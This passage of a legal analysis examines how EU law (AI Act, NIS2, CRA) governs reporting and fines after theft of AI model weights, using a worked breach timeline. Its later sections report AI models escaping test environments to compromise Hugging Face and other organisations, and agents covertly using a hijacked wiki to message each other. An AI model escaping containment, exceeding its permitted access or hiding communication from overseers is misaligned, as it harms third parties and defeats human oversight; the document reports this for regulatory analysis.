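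The Commission also intends to propose criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code calls for. The plan ties the criteria to model evaluations, which are different from the outside security reviews in Appendix 4.5. A provider that wants someone to test whether its weights can be stolen will probably still have to judge for itself whether the testers are good enough.

The third action is a blueprint, due by the end of 2026, on how providers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It will add no obligations for providers, but it should include security criteria for the organisations that get access, which may help a provider decide which ones to trust. These organisations would normally use the model through an interface, so the criteria are unlikely to determine how the provider should protect the model's weights.

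### What the example company can use now

The US developer would gain nothing by waiting for a standard before securing its second model. It could use prEN 18282 to improve its checks on training data and ETSI EN 304 223 to look for gaps in its basic security. It could also cite both in its Model Report, which under the Code covers how far its protections align with standards or other guidance. It should describe prEN 18282 as a draft, because the text may change before the vote.

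When the company buys equipment to store its encryption keys, it could ask for an EUCC certificate at the high assurance level. This takes the company little effort, since the manufacturer has to go through the evaluation.

A certificate for the whole company may become worthwhile once Ireland has a NIS2 law and a certification scheme exists. The company should then apply through the legal entity that controls the research machines, or the new certificate will have the same gap as its current one.

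## Incident reports and supervision in 2026: one breach under several laws

A single break-in at an AI developer can create reporting duties under the AI Act, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Each law has its own definition of a reportable event, its own deadlines and its own authority to inform. Certificates and standards don't change these duties, but a company that has rehearsed its incident process well will find the deadlines easier to meet.

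### Triggers and deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the Code gives its signatories specific deadlines. The CRA's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers products placed on the market before that date.

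| | AI Act, as the Code applies it | NIS2 | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | Significant incident at a covered company | Actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or severe incident affecting its security |
| First report | 2 days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights. 10 days: a death. 15 days: other serious harm | 24 hours | 24 hours |
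| Second report | None | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Updates | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | On request, plus a progress report if the incident is still going on when the final report is due | On request |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | One month after the 72-hour report, or one month after the company has dealt with a longer incident | Vulnerability: 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Incident: one month after the 72-hour report |
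| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National incident response team or supervisor | National incident response team and ENISA, through one platform |
| Early content | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and its advice to the authorities | Whether the company suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries; then severity and technical traces of the intrusion | Countries or suspected cause; then the nature of the problem, fixes and what users can do |
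| Final content | All of this, plus root cause and related patterns such as near misses | Full description, likely cause, countermeasures and effects in other countries | Severity, impact, likely cause and fixes |

Under the Code, a signatory must report a breach if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to it, and can't wait until it is certain. The signatory may leave gaps in the first report if it records what it doesn't yet know.

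The first NIS2 and CRA reports are short because their main purpose is to get help to the victim and warn everyone else. Under NIS2, the national team should reply within 24 hours where possible and give advice if the company asks. The Code's first report comes later and must include much more explanation.

Five days is a long time if a thief has a model that is good at hacking. A national team could learn of the theft on a Tuesday and the AI Office only at the weekend, because neither NIS2 nor the CRA requires these reports to be forwarded to the AI Office. But five days is the maximum, and a sensible company would phone the office on the first day.

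Recital (j) of the Code says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and NIS2 says that notification alone does not increase a company's liability. Neither stops an authority from acting on what it learns from a report.

### Do stolen weights count?

Under NIS2, the theft of an unreleased model's weights counts as a significant incident, at least for cloud providers and the other digital companies with detailed EU rules. According to Springlex's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024), an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights of an unreleased model fit this definition.

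A company with very poor security might not meet the last part of the definition. But the same article also covers any incident that could cause a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Investigating a theft like this one and rebuilding the affected systems could easily cost that much.

The trade secret test doesn't require any service to stop working, which weakens the argument that the directive doesn't cover theft from a research cluster. A lab that NIS2 covers only as a research organisation would have to use the directive's more general test, which requires severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

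The Code explicitly covers theft, but its wording is slightly awkward because the deadlines apply where a model's "involvement" led to the harm, and a stolen model hasn't done anything. The glossary in the European Commission's text removes most of the doubt. It defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. Under this definition, a signatory should report an intruder who opened the file even if it can't prove that the intruder took a copy.

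A provider that hasn't signed the Code can more easily argue that the theft of its model weights is not a serious incident. The AI Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), refers to an AI system that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Stolen weights have not yet caused any of these. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count exfiltration as a serious security breach, and the AI Office would surely want to know about it, but the guidelines can't add to the Act's definition.

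The CRA's reporting duty concerns the flaw used to steal the weights and the effect on the product's security. The CRA doesn't treat the theft itself as an incident.

### A breach at the example company

Suppose the US developer has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. On Monday 7 December 2026, it discovers that an intruder has used a flaw in its app's servers to reach the research machines and copy the weights of its unreleased second model. Ireland has no NIS2 law yet, so the NIS2 entries below show what the company would have to do if one were in force.

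| Hours since first alert | Time | What happens | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 09:00 | A monitoring tool flags unusual outgoing traffic | Nothing yet, but it should start a log |
| 3 | Monday, 12:00 | Engineers confirm that an intruder used an unknown flaw in the app's server software | CRA and NIS2 clocks start |
| 8 | Monday, 17:00 | Logs show that the intruder copied the second model's weights | The Code's five-day clock starts |
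| 27 | Tuesday, 12:00 | | 24-hour warnings under the CRA and NIS2 |
| 51 | Wednesday, 12:00 | The company fixes the flaw | The CRA's 14-day period starts |
| 75 | Thursday, 12:00 | | 72-hour reports under the CRA and NIS2 |
| 128 | Saturday, 17:00 | | First report to the AI Office |
| | 23 December | | Final CRA report on the vulnerability |
| | 9 January 2027 | | First four-week update to the AI Office |
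| | 10 January | | Final CRA and NIS2 reports on the incident |
| | 6 February | | Second update to the AI Office |
| | 1 March | The company considers the incident resolved | |
| | 30 April | | Final report to the AI Office |

The start times are open to argument. For NIS2, noon is the safer choice, because a confirmed intruder on servers that hold customers' messages is probably a significant incident by itself. The company could argue that it became aware of such an incident only at 17:00, when it knew about the weights. The log matters because the company may have to show months later who knew what at each hour.

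The CRA applies because the servers that the app needs are part of the product. The company must report both the exploited flaw and the incident, and inform affected users, including about any steps they can take to protect themselves. It can describe the whole matter in its CRA reports without mentioning the second model. If the intruder also read users' conversations, the EU's data protection law requires another 72-hour report, this one to the data protection authority.

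The CRA reports probably go to Ireland, because the CRA, like NIS2, can fall back on the EU country where the company has the most employees.

It is hard to say when the incident is over, because nobody can reverse the theft. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Because of the words "if possible", the company can treat the incident as resolved even though the thief still has the weights. But fixing the flaw on Wednesday isn't enough for that. The company must also have dealt with the risks that a stolen copy creates, for instance by working out what the model could help a criminal do and warning those who may need to prepare.

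The company should also limit each report to what its recipient needs. The AI Office needs a detailed account of how the thief reached the weights. The Irish team needs the technical traces of the intrusion so that it can warn others, but it doesn't need to know where the company keeps its remaining copies.

The developer's data centre provider probably has nothing to report. An incident at such a provider can include a loss of confidentiality, as Springlex's *Article 8 Significant incidents with regard to data centre service providers* (2024) shows, but here the intruder came in through the developer's own software. If someone had walked into the data centre instead, the provider might have had to file its own NIS2 report, and the developer would have depended on the provider for the facts.

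### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the best-known real case, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The case involved no stolen weights. The Next Web reported that two models took part, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol.

OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the case, according to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. Anthropic's incident involved a Claude model that reached three outside organisations during testing. The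 AI Office later found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the AI Act but that future cases may not be. Both conclusions have support in the rules.

There are three arguments that the breach was reportable. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, and the Code's five-day reporting category expressly includes cyberattacks. One of the models was already a commercial product, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the Act did not apply. Recital 115 of the Act also refers to serious incidents that result from the "development or use" of a model, which would include testing.

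A future case could differ in several ways. It might involve only an unreleased model. The provider might not have signed the Code, in which case only the Act's narrower list of harms would apply. Meta, for example, refused to sign in 2025, and *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal newsletter republished by Huxiu, lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that got into outside systems during evaluations last summer. A model might also get into a system without doing any identifiable damage.

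### Does the Act reach a model that nobody has released?

The newsletter on Huxiu sets out the argument that the Act doesn't apply. The argument combines the Act's research exclusion with its definition of a provider. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU. If a company has never supplied a model there, the duties in Article 55, including reporting and security, seem not to apply to that model.

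OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The argument therefore applies to a real case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend, and also covered a similar incident with Google's Gemini.

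Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, by contrast, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. Recital 97 of the Act gives this view some support. It treats a provider's own model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system that it offers to others. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. A lab that uses an unreleased model every day to write and test the software it sells may not qualify for that exemption.

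Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In that case, the AI Office would examine how the company manages the risks of developing its models, and wouldn't need to show that the particular model was on the market.

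The exclusion probably covers a model that a lab trains, tests and deletes without using it for anything else. The case for excluding a model that does daily work inside the company looks much weaker. Signatories to the Code have less room to dispute that they should report incidents, since they have promised to do so "along the entire model lifecycle". But the Code can't make that promise a legal duty if Article 55 doesn't apply, and companies can be fined only for breaching the Act.

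### What Hugging Face may have owed

Hugging Face, the victim, did not have to report the breach under the AI Act because it did not provide the models that attacked it. The CRA's reporting duty did not apply until two months later.

NIS2 is the most likely source of a duty to report. Hugging Face stores customers' models and data and rents them computing power, which is much closer to an ordinary cloud service than a model interface is. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality or integrity of data connected with the service. This applies even if no human wanted to harm Hugging Face, because the first warning is due within 24 hours, when an unexplained intruder looks malicious whoever or whatever it turns out to be.

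Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, so France would be the natural place for its main establishment in the EU. But France, like Ireland, had not passed its NIS2 law by then, which creates the same practical obstacle as for the example company. French rules from before NIS2 may still have required a report. If the models reached personal data, Hugging Face would also have had 72 hours to tell a data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

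An AI incident can therefore leave the developer reporting to the AI Office and the victim reporting to a national team, with neither authority seeing both reports. Combining the reports matters more than in an ordinary breach, because the developer has the only record of what the model did, while only the victim knows what it reached.

### Incidents without obvious damage

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm an incident causes, but some unusual incidents in 2026 caused little measurable harm. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. According to The Next Web, nothing was stolen and no deadline in the Code obviously fits.

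OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki anyway. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had arrived but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

OpenAI, by contrast, filed no formal report about a security incident called "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

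The Code requires signatories to track near misses, but to mention them in a report only if they seem connected to a serious incident. That seems a mistake for models that can act by themselves. If an agent gets out and does nothing harmful, its escape still shows that the barriers around it don't work, and those barriers may also protect the weights. Lowering the reporting threshold only for models that leave their test environment would avoid most of the paperwork that would overwhelm the AI Office if signatories had to report every odd event.

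### Who supervises and who can fine

| | AI Act duties on models | NIS2 | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AI Office, for the whole EU | Authority in the country of main establishment | National market surveillance authorities |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €10 million or 2% for essential entities and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches, including failure to report |
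| Other powers | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them | Inspect, audit, order changes, seek a temporary ban on managers | Order fixes, restrict, withdraw or recall products |
| Available since | 2 August 2026 | The date of each national law | Mostly from 11 December 2027 |

"At least" in the NIS2 column means that a member state must allow fines up to that level and may allow higher ones.

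The CRA's article on fines doesn't apply until December 2027. A manufacturer that misses a CRA report before then breaks the law but seems to risk no fine under the CRA itself. Relying on this would still be foolish, since the same facts may come out in a report under another law.

The AI Office can first ask for documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts if it chooses. It can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules on models, refusing access to a model, or giving incomplete or misleading answers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described the start of these powers as the end of a grace period. The provider can see the preliminary findings and reply before the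 Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A company can be fined for misleading the AI Office about the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, even if its model weights are secure. An example would be claiming that the certificate covers all the weights when it covers only the customer-facing service.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

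The Commission's first known step was to request information from companies. It said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 of them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the requests to developers of the most advanced models covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

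On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as the first real test of the Act's limits. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

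By early December, this had led to no fine or formal investigation. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January, while a spokesperson for the Commission said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

OpenAI could also object to a fine for the Hugging Face breach itself, because the breach happened in July, before the article on fines began to apply on 2 August. EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining OpenAI for a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that still didn't cover escapes from testing, or for a poor answer to its questions.

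Uuk reported in October that critics think the office is moving too slowly and has too few people. Before the new powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

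That complaint applies strongly to the protection of weights. The office can read a Model Report, but forty people can't test every provider's defences, so for some time it will rely on outside reviews and on what comes out after a breach. Good independent evidence therefore has more practical value than its legal status suggests. Weak security at a company with good paperwork could also go unnoticed until somebody steals something.

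### Can three authorities fine a company for one breach?

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. It applies to criminal proceedings, but the Court of Justice decides whether a penalty is criminal by how severe and punitive it is rather than by what the law calls it, and fines based on a percentage of turnover can easily qualify as criminal.

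The ban has exceptions. The Court's *bpost* judgment of March 2022 concerned two fines on the Belgian postal company bpost over the same pricing system, €2.3 million from the postal regulator and then €37.4 million from the competition authority. The Court said that the same facts can be penalised twice if the two laws pursue different, complementary aims and clear rules make the duplication predictable and let the authorities coordinate. The proceedings must also be coordinated and close together in time, and the total penalty must be no more than the seriousness of the offences justifies.

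The three laws probably pass the test on aims, because the AI Act protects the public from dangerous models, NIS2 keeps services running and the CRA keeps products secure. They do less well on coordination, because no procedure sets out how the AI Office and an Irish NIS2 supervisor should divide up a case. A company facing two fines would have a good argument on that point.

The laws contain few rules on fining a company twice for the same breach. NIS2 bars a fine where a data protection authority has already fined the company for the same conduct, but it has no similar rule for fines under the AI Act. The CRA requires authorities to take account of earlier fines by other market surveillance authorities for similar breaches, but the AI Office isn't a market surveillance authority.

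If the example company had a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fines would be €30 million under the AI Act, €20 million under NIS2 and €25 million under the CRA, or €75 million in all. An authority would rarely impose the maximum, and the total would have to be proportionate. But the ban on double punishment wouldn't necessarily remove any of the three fines. Leaving the app's flaw open, failing to separate the research machines and telling the AI Office too late are different failures, so each can have its own penalty even if the same thief exposed them all.

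The ban also applies only when the same person is punished twice. If the AI Office fined the American parent and an Irish supervisor fined the subsidiary, each would have been punished once. A group that splits its legal entities to keep its research outside NIS2 may also weaken this defence.

### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where a company could report an incident once to meet its duties under several laws. It would cover NIS2 and the EU's rules on data protection, financial firms, electronic identity and operators of critical infrastructure. It would build on the platform for CRA reports.

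The proposed entry point for incident reports does not cover serious incidents under the AI Act. The proposal belongs to a package on data and cybersecurity that is separate from the AI amendments of July 2026, and those amendments didn't add these incidents to the entry point either. Companies can't use the entry point yet because the European Parliament and the Council must first approve it, and ENISA must then build and test it.

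Two reasonable arguments support keeping AI reports separate. A report on stolen weights describes exactly how someone got past a company's defences, and every extra authority that receives it could leak it. The AI Office also wants information about the model's outputs and dangers that is of little use to a national incident team.

But the opening facts are the same for every recipient: when the intruder got in, what they reached and whether the attack is still going on. A short first notice could go to everyone, including the AI Office, with the sensitive details following separately. The office would then have learned about the example company's stolen model on Tuesday instead of Saturday.
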